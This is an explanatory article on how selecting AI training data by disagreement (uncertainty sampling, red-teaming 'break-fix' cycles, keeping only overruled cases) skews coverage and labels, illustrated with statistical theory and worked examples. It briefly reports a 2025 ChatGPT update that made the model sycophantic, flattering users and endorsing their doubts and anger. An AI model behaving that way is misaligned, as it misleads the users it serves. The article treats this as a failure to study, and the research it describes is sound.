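# How disagreement-driven data curation distorts the coverage of a model's learned values

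## What disagreement-driven curation is and why it is used

Disagreement-driven curation means choosing an AI model's training examples from cases where the model and people diverge. The model may be unsure of an answer, a person may have made it fail, or a reviewer may have overruled it. Developers ask people to label these cases, or keep them and drop the rest, and then train the model on the result. Much of the data that shapes how chat assistants behave, including what they refuse and how they respond to a distressed user, comes from this kind of curation. The resulting dataset has a far higher share of problem cases than ordinary use does, and few or no cases where nothing went wrong.

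### One pipeline from start to finish

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, in August 2025, it was still preparing better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company then defined the problem, measured it, had outside experts review the definitions, retrained the model, and measured again.

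To define the problem, OpenAI wrote guides that describe what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies to it are good or bad. To measure it, the company used real conversations, user research and a set of test conversations chosen as likely to draw a bad reply. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal replies and some rated the model's replies, and the raters agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI then retrained the model, put the new version into ChatGPT on 3 October, and compared it with the August version on live traffic and on the hard test conversations.

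Developers also find failures through user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which concerns the document describing how the company wants its models to behave, describes a plan to keep adding test prompts from real use that the models did not yet handle well.

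### How labels change a model

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good answers, written by people or existing models, and adjust the model to make such answers more probable.

Other methods start from comparisons. A judge reads two or more replies to the same prompt and marks the best one, and these records together form preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the preference data to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. The chat model then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the chat model the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over replies.

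Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use the separate reward model. For each pair in the data, its objective is to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference copy of the model (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DRIFT*).

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO train only on the prompts in the dataset. RLHF can use a wider range of prompts in its reinforcement learning stage, but the reward model then has to score replies in situations where it may have no human judgements to learn from. With all three methods, the model's behaviour on a prompt unlike any in the data depends on how its training generalises.

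### Three ways of selecting

**Selection by the model's uncertainty.** In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples that people label next. The simplest form, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples the current model is least sure about. For a yes-or-no classifier, these are the examples with a predicted probability nearest to 0.5 (*A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning*, 2018). In query by committee, several models label the same unlabelled examples, and those with the most disagreement go to human annotators (*Active Learning for Mention Detection*, 2009). Both methods choose examples before anyone knows what label the annotator will give. Active learning is an old approach that is still in use, and *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys its use with large language models.

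In adversarial data collection, developers pay people to write examples that a particular model gets wrong. The collection is dynamic when developers retrain the model between rounds. Dynabench, an online platform introduced in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), works this way. Red teaming is the version common in safety work, in which testers deliberately probe a model for harmful or unwanted behaviour. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle that Microsoft used for its small Phi-3 language models. An independent red team attacked candidate models, sometimes by asking directly for harmful content and sometimes with encoded text or known tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The training team built new datasets from the reported weaknesses, retrained the model by supervised fine-tuning and DPO, ran its tests, and handed the next candidate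 back to the red team.

Software can now generate the attacks. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that automatically turns a pool of risky requests into attacks on the current model, adapts some of them to the model's replies, and uses the results to guide the next round of training. Whether the attacker is a person or a program, the prompts are not a sample of ordinary traffic, and which ones succeed depends on the model's weaknesses at the time of the attack.

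In **selection on the verdict**, a developer keeps an example because of the label a person gave it, for instance only when the label contradicts the model. Wang and colleagues worked with 88,920 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Users showed dissatisfaction with a reply in about 12% of them and satisfaction in about 5%. GPT-4 inferred these labels, using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. For the main training, the team kept the dissatisfied conversations. The reply that drew the objection became the rejected half of a preference pair, and the model wrote the preferred half after receiving the user's objection and an instruction to improve. No person confirmed that the new reply was better.

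When a model contradicts an annotation, curators need not assume that the model is wrong. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a vision model whose developers sort its errors after each training round and send representative cases for review. The review sometimes shows that the original annotation was wrong, and the developers change a label only after that review.

Working pipelines mix these methods with one another and with ordinary data. Microsoft blended its safety datasets with standard preference data. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a filter for hateful, sexual, violent and similar text. Annotators received three parallel streams of production data: a random sample, texts that the current filter scored above a threshold, and texts with scores closest to 0.5. OpenAI included the random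 stream to keep part of the data in line with real traffic.

### Why developers select

Labeling data takes time, and some labels require rare skills. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that, for speech recognition, marking the words in one minute of audio takes about ten minutes, and marking the individual sounds takes nearly seven hours. Marking genes and diseases in scientific text often requires a biologist with a doctorate. Judging a reply to a person who may be suicidal requires a clinician, who is at least as expensive to hire.

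Failures are also rare in random traffic. If 1 response in 1,000 is a failure, labeling 10,000 random responses yields about 10 failures. At one minute per label, that is almost 17 hours of work per failure. Collecting 1,000 failures would require a million labels, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. If a selection rule raises the share of failures twentyfold, labeling 10,000 selected responses yields about 200.

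Real rates can be lower still. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or an average of one message in a random sample of 10,000, and the model may well handle that message properly. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in 0.017% of the prompts they sampled. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than two on average, and nearly one in five such samples would contain none. Their active learning found up to 22 times as many undesired texts in rare categories as random sampling did, and they concluded that active learning "is a necessity" for this kind of work.

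The remaining reason is that a model appears to learn little from examples where it already agrees with the label. The standard training rule shifts a classifier's score in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability it gives the correct label, so the shift is fifty times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99. Settles illustrates the benefit with 400 artificial points in two clouds, one for each class. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels correctly classifies about 70% of the remaining points, compared with about 90% when the 30 labels are chosen near its own dividing line. Kiela and colleagues justify adversarial collection differently. They consider the average case much less interesting than the worst case for systems in critical use.

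The saving in Settles's example depends on his stated assumption that the model can already account for the points far from the line. This assumption holds for two tidy clusters. But if a third cluster lay well inside one class's region and carried the other class's label, the model would be confidently wrong about it, and uncertainty sampling would be unlikely to select its points for labeling.

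### Checked agreement and assumed agreement

Developers label data to get a model that behaves well in general, including on requests that no annotator has read. A model's learned values are the consistent patterns in what it prefers, accepts and refuses across situations, judged by its behaviour. Coverage is how much of the range of situations the model will face appears in its training data. Alignment data is the examples and judgements meant to bring the model's behaviour into line with what people want. An unsampled region is a set of situations for which developers gathered no or almost no alignment data.

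However developers choose a model's training data, it will leave some situations unsampled. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that "training can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors". A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Disagreement-driven curation makes the gaps in the data systematic, because it collects less data wherever the model seemed to be doing well. This leaves open how the model will behave in situations that produced no disagreement and in those that nobody looked at.

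Checked agreement and assumed agreement look alike in a dataset of failures. Agreement is checked when a person has examined the model's response and found it acceptable, and assumed when nobody has examined the response and no objection has reached the developer.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a content filter at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, that uses a model to score images simpler systems could not settle. Items above a threshold go to human reviewers. Items below it, about 42% of the total, pass automatically, and most get a human label only if an audit selects them. From the audits, the team estimated that around 13% of the low-quality items in this stream had passed. Without audits, those errors would have counted as agreement, and the team warns that naive retraining on the available labels can "amplify blind spots". The team therefore records each item's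 chance of being audited and weights the audited items by the inverse of that chance, so an audited item that had a 1-in-50 chance counts as fifty.

Chat data contain little explicit approval to check against. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified user messages from more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again with some feedback or clarification, and in 1.25% they expressed praise or satisfaction. Another 40% were new requests, but a user who moves on may be content or may have given up. According to a figure Wang and colleagues cite, only 1 to 3% of users give explicit ratings, and those who do often hold extreme opinions.

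The same difficulty arises when a person supervises a machine and steps in only when it goes wrong. Many behaviours could avoid an intervention, and they may not be equally good. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) therefore studies how to learn from interventions without assuming that a lack of intervention identifies a single correct behaviour.

Checking also has limits, because a person can approve a response without considering a property that later matters. OpenAI's tests before its April 2025 update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering them or endorsing their doubts and anger. The company saw the problem after release and began withdrawing the update three days later. Users had approved the model's responses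 overall, but their agreement on sycophancy was still assumed.

Even a sound review of a model's responses helps training only if its results stay in the data. A developer who reviews 1,000 responses, finds 990 acceptable and trains only on the other 10 learns about the model from all 1,000 but leaves the 990 approvals out of its training.

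## The statistics of labelling only what a model is unsure about

Uncertainty sampling is only as reliable as the model's confidence. Statisticians have studied the problem with simple classifiers, for which they can calculate the lowest achievable error and check whether a selection rule reaches it. Some rules provably do, but the common rule of labelling the point nearest the model's current dividing line can fail to reach it no matter how many points are labelled.

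### A group that never gets a label

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a small example. The data lie along a line in four separate groups, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points from left to right. Each point has a hidden label, plus or minus. The first group is all minus, and the second and fourth are all plus. In the third group, near the middle of the line, the left half is minus and the right half is plus. The learner has to use a threshold classifier, so it picks a cut-off and labels everything to the left minus and everything to the right plus.

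No cut-off classifies every point correctly. The best one lies between the first and second groups and misclassifies only the left half of the third group, for an error of 2.5%. A cut-off in the middle of the third group classifies that group correctly but misclassifies all of the second, for an error of 5%.

Uncertainty sampling then runs as follows:

1. The learner gets labels for a few random points. The outer groups hold 90% of the data, so a sample of five comes entirely from them 59% of the time.
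2. It places its cut-off between the minus points on the left and the plus points on the right, which puts the cut-off in the third group.
3. It asks for the label of the nearest unlabeled point, which also lies in the third group.
4. The new label shifts the cut-off slightly within the third group, and the next query falls there too.

The cut-off converges on the middle of the third group, with an error of 5%. More labels do not help as long as the third group has unlabeled points left. A learner that labeled random points would eventually find the cut-off with 2.5% error. Statisticians call a method consistent if it converges on the best classifier available to it as the number of labels grows without limit, so uncertainty sampling is not consistent.

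The final cut-off classifies every labeled point correctly, so the failure can't be detected from the labeled data. The classifier also classifies 95% of the data correctly overall, but its errors are concentrated in the second group, where it gets every point wrong. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse with many features than with one, since there are more places where such a group could be missed.

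### Missed clusters in text classification

The same thing happens with real documents. *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) examines classifiers trained by active learning to sort text into categories. A follow-up, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007), describes the "missed cluster effect". The relevant documents for a category often form several separate clusters, and active learning can settle on the boundary of one and miss the others. In a collection of Reuters news articles, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters after 100 rounds.

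The follow-up tested 43 news categories, starting each with five relevant and five irrelevant documents and running 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling. In one category, a classifier trained on all the available labels found 77% of the relevant documents. The actively trained one found 54%, although 83% of the documents it flagged were relevant. In another category, the actively trained classifier found only 23% of the relevant documents, although 84% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Someone who checked only the flagged documents would have thought both actively trained classifiers fairly good.

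As a partial remedy, Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried sampling only from documents containing words typical of those already labeled. This raised the share of relevant documents found by a relative 5.1% on average, but made no difference for the smallest categories. The 2006 paper had already found that the bias in actively chosen training data makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned a category at all. It presents evidence that no general and efficient remedy exists, although it describes situations in which active learning can succeed.

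In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) attribute missed clusters to the same unjustified confidence that misled the learner in Dasgupta's example. They built a test collection for finding names in text, in which a rare type of name never shared a sentence with a common type. The learner started with 20 sentences that contained no names. When it picked words one at a time, it ignored the rare type until it had labels for more than 4,000 words. When it picked whole sentences, that number rose to almost 30,000.

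Unlike the learner in Dasgupta's example, this one did eventually find the rare type. But a developer with a smaller budget would have stopped with a classifier that handled the common type reasonably well and had not learned the rare one. Ordinary text offers some protection against this. In a set of news articles, 31% of the sentences that mentioned a person also mentioned an organisation, so sentences chosen for one also brought in examples of the other. Tomanek and colleagues conclude that labelling whole sentences avoids missed classes when the classes occur together often enough.

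### Asking wherever good classifiers disagree

Nearest-to-the-line sampling goes wrong because it measures confidence with a single classifier. When all the labels so far come from the outer groups, any cut-off between those groups fits the labels as well as the one in the middle does, and these cut-offs disagree about every point in the second and third groups.

The CAL algorithm, named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, keeps track of the version space, the set of all permitted classifiers that fit every label so far. Points arrive one at a time. If every classifier in the version space gives the new point the same label, CAL infers that label. If any two differ, it requests the label and discards the classifiers that got the point wrong. The region of disagreement is the set of points on which at least two of the remaining classifiers differ, and CAL requests labels only there.

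CAL is safe if one of the permitted classifiers is perfect, because that classifier never leaves the version space, so the remaining classifiers are right whenever they are unanimous. Without a perfect classifier the guarantee fails, as the example of the four groups shows. If a minus point from the third group arrives before any point from the second, CAL discards every cut-off to the left of that point, including the best one. The remaining cut-offs all label the second group minus, so CAL never requests a label from it and ends with 5% error. If a point from the second group arrives first, CAL ends at the best cut-off. The second group holds 5% of the data and the minus half of the third holds 2.5%, so CAL gets the worse result about one time in three.

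*A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) solved this problem with an algorithm now known as DHM. For each new point, DHM fits two classifiers to the data so far, one that must label the point plus and one that must label it minus. If one has a sufficiently higher error rate, DHM infers the other's label. Otherwise it requests the true label. The required gap comes from a bound on how far error rates in a sample can stray from the true rates, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A single minus in the third group therefore cannot eliminate the best cut-off. DHM keeps requesting labels in the second group until it has enough evidence to tell 5% error from 2.5%.

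Some of the labels in DHM's training data are inferred and can be wrong, but the method is still sound for two reasons. First, every point that arrives stays in the data, with either a requested or an inferred label, so the mix of situations matches the stream. Second, every classifier still under consideration agrees with each inferred label, so a wrong one changes all their error rates by the same amount and preserves their ranking. A dataset that contains only failures has no such inferred labels, whereas a developer following DHM would have kept the 990 acceptable responses in the earlier example.

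The number of labels these algorithms need depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. Researchers measure this with the disagreement coefficient, θ. Let the distance between two classifiers be the share of the data on which they give different labels. Take all the classifiers within distance r of the best one, and let D(r) be the share of the data on which at least two of them differ. Then

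θ = the largest value of D(r) / r over all r > 0.

For classifiers that are cut-offs on a line, those within distance r of the best one have cut-offs within a share r of the data on either side of it, so D(r) is 2r and θ is 2. When θ is bounded and a perfect classifier exists, the number of labels CAL needs grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the target error, compared with 1/ε for random labeling. Dasgupta gives the example of a cut-off that takes a million random labels to find but about 20 with a binary search. Recent papers still use the coefficient. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) applies it to linear classifiers, and *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies it to learning rewards.

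Rare exceptions make θ large. Suppose that each classifier labels everything inside some interval plus and everything outside it minus, and that the true interval holds 1% of the data. A tiny interval anywhere on the line differs from the true one on only slightly more than 1% of the data. The classifiers within that distance of the best one therefore include a tiny interval at every location, so together they disagree about the entire line. This makes θ at least 100. The algorithm has to request a label for every point until it finds one inside the true interval. Dasgupta and colleagues observed this phase in experiments, and its length was roughly proportional to one over the interval's share of the data. So for a rare exception of this kind, safe active learning at first needs as many labels as random sampling.

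Active learning also reduces the number of labels by less when even the best classifier makes errors. If that classifier errs on a share ν of the data and the learner aims for an error rate very close to ν, known lower bounds show that active learning needs at least about ν times as many labels as passive learning. Earlier analyses also multiplied the label count by θ, which could cancel the advantage. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) presents an algorithm that removes θ from the leading term and proves that every class of classifiers benefits from active learning when no classifier is perfect. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that choosing examples by disagreement is harmful in itself.

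These guarantees hold only if the stream is a random sample of the situations in which the classifier will work. Even then, the classifier is only guaranteed to match the best one in a class fixed in advance. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) write in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* that data collected with a version space may not be freely reusable for a different algorithm or class of classifiers, because the collection process is biased. This matters if a developer wants to train a new model on examples that an older one selected.

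The algorithm must also determine which classifiers are still candidates. Dasgupta points out that the available bounds are usually very loose, so DHM keeps too many classifiers and requests far too many labels. When he tested it with an ideal bound that no real user could calculate, it requested fewer than 70 of 500 labels, but it had no advantage over random labeling until the error had fallen to about 8%, when the lowest possible error was 5%. A practical system avoids these problems by using one current model, or a small committee of models, in place of the version space. But a committee can agree on the wrong label. If each member learned from the outer groups alone and placed its cut-off near the middle, they would all label the second group minus.

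Another way to avoid the problem is to choose a region and then label random points within it. Dasgupta describes a method that sorts the unlabeled data into nested clusters. The learner chooses a cluster but not the individual points, so the labels it receives fairly represent that cluster. It stops sampling a cluster only when the labels suggest that nearly all its members share a label, and it splits clusters that turn out to be mixed. In the four-group example, a random sample from the left side of the line would eventually include a plus from the second group. How much labelling this avoids depends on how well the clusters match the labels.

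### Weighting by the chance of selection

One can also select unevenly and correct for it afterwards. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) have the learner request each label with some probability p and weight the labeled example by 1/p. The Pinterest team weighted its audited items in the same way. The correction works because a point with loss L (a number for how badly the classifier does on it) contributes L/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is p × L/p = L, whatever the value of p.

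Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that training on the weighted examples is consistent for any data and any finite class of classifiers, provided that p stays above some fixed positive value. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, a 2026 paper on the theory of such methods, keeps the same condition. The lower limit on p matters because a few examples with very large weights can dominate the result. The general guarantee allows for up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary training, where p is the lowest probability, so a minimum of 0.1 gives a factor of 200. This is a worst case, and in the 2009 experiments the method substantially reduced the number of labels without hurting accuracy.

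Later tests were less encouraging about reusing selected examples. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) examined whether weighted examples selected by one classifier could train a different kind of classifier. These examples seemed more reusable than those chosen by uncertainty sampling, but with many unpredictable exceptions. With small samples, the weights sometimes added so much variability that the results were worse than without them.

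The 1/p scheme suits data that arrive in a stream. Developers more often have a fixed pool of N unlabeled examples and pick from it repeatedly, without putting the chosen ones back. The selection probabilities then change at every step, and simple 1/p weights give a biased estimate. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives two corrections for this case. Both estimate the risk (the average loss over the whole population).

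The first is PURE, the plain unbiased risk estimator. Let q be the probability with which the learner picked its m-th example, and L the loss on that example. On average, L/(Nq) equals the total loss of the examples not picked before step m, divided by N. PURE adds the known losses of the earlier picks, also divided by N, to get an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the full pool. It makes one such estimate at each step and averages them over all M labeled examples.

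PURE has an odd side effect, which is that early picks count for more than late ones. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000 and purely random selection, the first pick gets a weight of 1.099 and the last 0.901, although nothing distinguishes them. LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, combines the same step-by-step estimates in different proportions to remove this effect. It gives the m-th pick the weight

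v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

At step m, N − m + 1 examples are left, so random selection means q = 1/(N − m + 1), and every weight is exactly 1. The first pick's weight falls to about 0.19 if it was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection, and rises to about 1.9 if it was half as likely.

### What no weight can recover

All these corrections need every example to have some chance of selection. In PURE, the term L/(Nq) averages over the examples that the learner could have picked. An example with zero probability never enters that average, and no weight can bring it in, because 1/q does not exist when q is zero. Farquhar and colleagues show that PURE and LURE then fall short by the same amount:

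expected estimate = true risk − (total loss of the ineligible examples) / N.

Suppose a selection rule can never pick 100 of the 1,000 examples in a pool. If the model's mean loss is 2 on those 100 and 0.2 on the other 900, the true average is (100 × 2 + 900 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.38, but the corrected estimate is 900 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.18. The missing 0.2 is the ineligible examples' share of the pool, 10%, times their mean loss of 2. More labels make the estimate more precise, but it stays centred on 0.18. The labelled data would be the same if the model had zero loss on the 100 ineligible examples, in which case 0.18 would be the true average.

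This bias harms some uses more than others. DHM never requests labels where all the remaining classifiers agree, and it still finds the best classifier, because a region that adds the same loss to every candidate cannot change their ranking. One version of the 2009 weighting method sets p according to how much the remaining classifiers' losses differ on a point, and it has the same property. Skipping a region harms training when the candidates differ there, as happens with the second group. Whether or not they differ, an estimate of overall performance is wrong unless the model's loss in the skipped region is zero.

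Standard uncertainty sampling always takes the most uncertain example, so at each step every other example has zero probability of being picked. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the uncertainty scores into probabilities and drawing from those, or picking at random some fraction of the time. The second option diverts few labels but gives little evidence about the examples the rule would otherwise never pick. If 5% of 200 labels go to random examples, only about one of those ten would come from the 100 that the rule would never pick. If that example was the first pick, LURE would give it a weight of about 16, so the estimate for the whole region would depend on one heavily weighted case. The probabilities also have to be set before anyone knows the label, and this condition fails when a developer keeps an example because of the verdict on it.

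### Why correction may not help a neural network

Farquhar and colleagues found that removing the bias improved linear regression but not the neural networks they tested. A straight line fitted to actively chosen points was pulled too far towards the unusual ones, and the team's weights brought it close to the line fitted to the whole pool. The neural networks had roughly 80,000 parameters and were trained to classify small images of handwritten digits and of clothing. PURE and LURE removed the bias from estimates of the risk, as intended, but the networks trained with them did no better on test data than those trained without weights, and in most of the comparisons they did slightly worse.

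The proposed explanation is that two biases cancel. Active learning picks hard examples, so the loss on the training data overstates the true risk. A flexible network also overfits, fitting its training examples better than new ones, so the training loss understates the risk. In the digit experiments the two effects were about the same size, so correcting only the first left the training loss too low. In linear regression there was little overfitting, so the correction helped without this drawback.

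Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using a type of network that favours simple functions when data are scarce and so overfits less. If cancellation was the reason, correcting the bias should have helped these networks. On regression datasets, the networks did overfit less than a standard alternative, and LURE removed the bias from the risk estimates, but training with LURE left performance on test data essentially unchanged.

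Murray and colleagues propose instead that the weights reduce bias but make the result vary more from sample to sample, and that the two effects offset each other. They also argue that the two biases in the original explanation are not directly comparable, because one of them is measured on the training data. Their test is weaker than it looks, because it requires the selection bias to be larger than the overfitting bias, and they report this inconsistently. In the introduction and final results, they say the selection bias was larger, at least on some datasets, but in another passage they say the overfitting bias was larger on the datasets shown.

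Weighting the training examples may also have little influence on a network that can fit all of them. A straight line usually can't pass through every point, so the weights determine which points it fits most closely, but a network that fits every point makes no such trade-off. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated an earlier study of image classifiers and confirmed that weights have a strong effect early in training, which then fades. Penalising large parameter values restored some of the effect, but in the repeat study only when the training data were balanced between classes.

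These results are good evidence that ignoring selection bias often reduces a neural network's average performance only slightly. They are much weaker evidence about regions with no data, because Farquhar and colleagues used selection rules that gave every example some chance of being chosen, and both teams measured average performance on test data resembling the pool. An average can hide a missed group. In Dasgupta's example, getting the entire second group wrong raises the overall error by only 2.5 percentage points. Farquhar and colleagues still recommend LURE for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting to the sampled data is no longer an issue.

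### When random sampling does better

Selecting examples near the dividing line can fail even if no group goes missing. Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, prove that random sampling gives a lower error for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, when the data have many more features than labelled examples. Their setting otherwise favours active learning, since the labels contain no errors, a perfect classifier exists, and in one version of the proof the learner even uses the perfect dividing line to choose its examples.

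In a model where one feature determines the label and the others are irrelevant, examples near the true dividing line have values close to zero on the relevant feature but vary as much as other examples on the irrelevant ones. A classifier trained on them gets a weak signal and a lot of noise, so it relies too heavily on the irrelevant features and its own dividing line tilts. Randomly chosen examples lie further from the true line on average and show more clearly which feature matters. Using the true line to choose examples makes the problem worse, because the learner then picks those with the weakest signal.

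The proof requires that many unlabeled examples lie close to the dividing line and that only a small share of the labels come from random sampling. With enough labels, sampling near the line becomes the better method. The same pattern appeared in 15 real datasets from fields such as finance, ecology and chemistry, each with more than 100 features. The experiments started with six random labels and went up to a quarter as many labels as features. On most of the datasets, random sampling was more likely to do better over a broad range of label counts. On nine of them, the typical best-case gain from sampling near the line was smaller than the typical worst-case loss.

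Removing the quarter or half of the examples closest to the line made active learning much more effective, as the theory predicts. But identifying those examples required a classifier trained on all the labels, and excluding examples close to the learner's own estimate of the line did not help. Mixing in random picks, the usual protection against missed groups, did not solve the problem either, and random sampling alone still did better at many budgets. These findings are compatible with Hanneke's theorem, which is about what the best possible algorithm can achieve, while Tifrea and colleagues analyse one popular rule with few labels. They also found that sampling near the line did poorly with deep networks on several image tasks, but whether their explanation applies to those networks is an open question.

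## What happens when only overruled cases are kept

Uncertainty sampling changes how often a question appears in the data. Keeping only overruled cases also changes the answer people appear to give, because the developer decides what to keep after seeing their answers.

### How the answer changes

Suppose users often ask a model for a crude joke about a politician, the model writes one, and 10% of reviewers think it should have refused. If the developer collects extra reviews of such requests because the model is unsure about them, about 10% of the extra reviews will also favour refusal. These requests then make up more of the data, but the split in opinion stays the same.

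Suppose the developer collects 1,000 reviews and keeps all 100 objections but only one in ten of the 900 approvals. The data then contain 100 objections and 90 approvals, so 53% of the reviews favour refusal. If the developer drops every approval, all the remaining reviews favour refusal.

In general, let d be the probability that a person contradicts the model on some kind of request, and let a be the probability that the developer keeps an example where the person agrees. If the developer keeps every contradiction, an example enters the data as a contradiction with probability d and as an agreement with probability a(1 − d). The share of contradictions in the kept data is therefore

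d / (d + a(1 − d)).

Selection multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 1/a, so contradictions become the majority once a falls below d/(1 − d), which is 0.11 when d is 10%. A model trained to give the most common answer would then switch from writing the joke to refusing.

| People who contradict the model | Share of kept data, a = 1 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.01 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
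| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

In the last column, a view that 1% of people hold looks the same as one that everybody holds.

How closely a trained model follows such data depends on the training, which starts from a model that already gives some answer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the case a = 0. The researchers fine-tuned two existing reward models, OpenAssistant and Tülu 3, on the preferences of people in seven countries. In one condition, they kept only the pairs of replies where a participant's choice contradicted the original reward model. They then measured how often each model picked the reply that other participants from the same country preferred.

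| Training data | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Only contradictions | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Only contradictions, weighted | 62.7% | 61.4% |

After training only on overruled cases, both models did worse than guessing. A model that reversed every choice of the original Tülu 3 would have scored about 37%, and the retrained model scored within about five points of a full reversal in each country. It appears to have learned mainly to reverse the original's choices. The retrained OpenAssistant model scored 63% on the pairs that the original got wrong, compared with 27% after training on all pairs. But these figures imply that it got only about 35% of the other pairs right.

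The weighted version gave a pair less influence the more strongly the original model had favoured the rejected reply. Weighting removed nearly all the damage, even though every training pair still contradicted the original model's preference. With a looser filter that kept 58% of the pairs, including some mild agreements, the weighted OpenAssistant model reached 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Selecting by disagreement can therefore beat random selection when the training limits how far the model moves. The benefit did not extend to Tülu 3, where both filtered and weighted versions scored slightly below the original model.

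### Correcting for known sampling rates

Epidemiologists have long selected study participants by outcome. In a case-control study of a rare disease, they recruit the available patients (the cases) and often an equal number of people without the disease (the controls). Half the participants then have the disease, however rare it is in the population, but researchers who know what fraction of each group they sampled can correct for this.

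Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, explain the correction using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for an outcome with probability p. If a study keeps positive outcomes at rate a₁ and negative ones at rate a₀, the log-odds in the sample equal the true log-odds plus log(a₁/a₀). In the joke example, the true log-odds of an objection are −2.20. Keeping every objection but only one approval in ten adds log(10) = 2.30, which gives 0.11, or a probability of 53%. Subtracting 2.30 recovers the original 10%. The sampling rate may differ between kinds of request, as long as the developer knows the rate for each kind.

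The correction is impossible when a = 0, because the shift is infinite, and when nobody recorded the rate. An objection share of 53% could come from a true share of 10% with a = 0.1, from 33% with a = 0.45, or from 1% with a = 0.009. A developer who discards the approvals can still recover the true share by recording how many there were for each kind of request. Complaints from users rarely come with such a count, since most satisfied users give no rating.

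Even with known rates, the correction can mislead if the statistical model is too simple. Fithian and Hastie invent a rare disease for which eating oatmeal raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. Their model has no term for this interaction, so it estimates a single effect of oatmeal for everyone. Fitted to the whole population, where most of the risk falls on people with a family history, the model estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. Fitted to a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds by 0.44. Subtracting the shift changes only the baseline risk, so oatmeal still appears protective. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection avoids this reversal but makes the estimates less precise.

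Fithian and Hastie also propose a method that deliberately keeps more of the surprising labels. A rough pilot model first estimates the probability p that an example has a positive label. The method keeps positive examples with probability 1 − p and negative ones with probability p, fits a new model to them, and adds back the pilot's coefficients. Where the pilot estimates a 10% chance of an objection, the method keeps 90% of the objections and 10% of the approvals. With a good pilot and a model of the right form, the estimates have only twice the variance of those from the full data, however small a fraction of the data is selected. Selecting on the verdict can therefore be efficient and accurate if agreements have a known, nonzero chance of selection and the developer applies the correction.

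### When the overruling verdict is wrong

Reviewers sometimes overrule the model by mistake. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers misjudge 2% of cases, they wrongly overrule the model in 1.98% of cases and rightly overrule it in 0.98%, so two thirds of the overruled cases have a wrong label. This fraction grows as the model improves.

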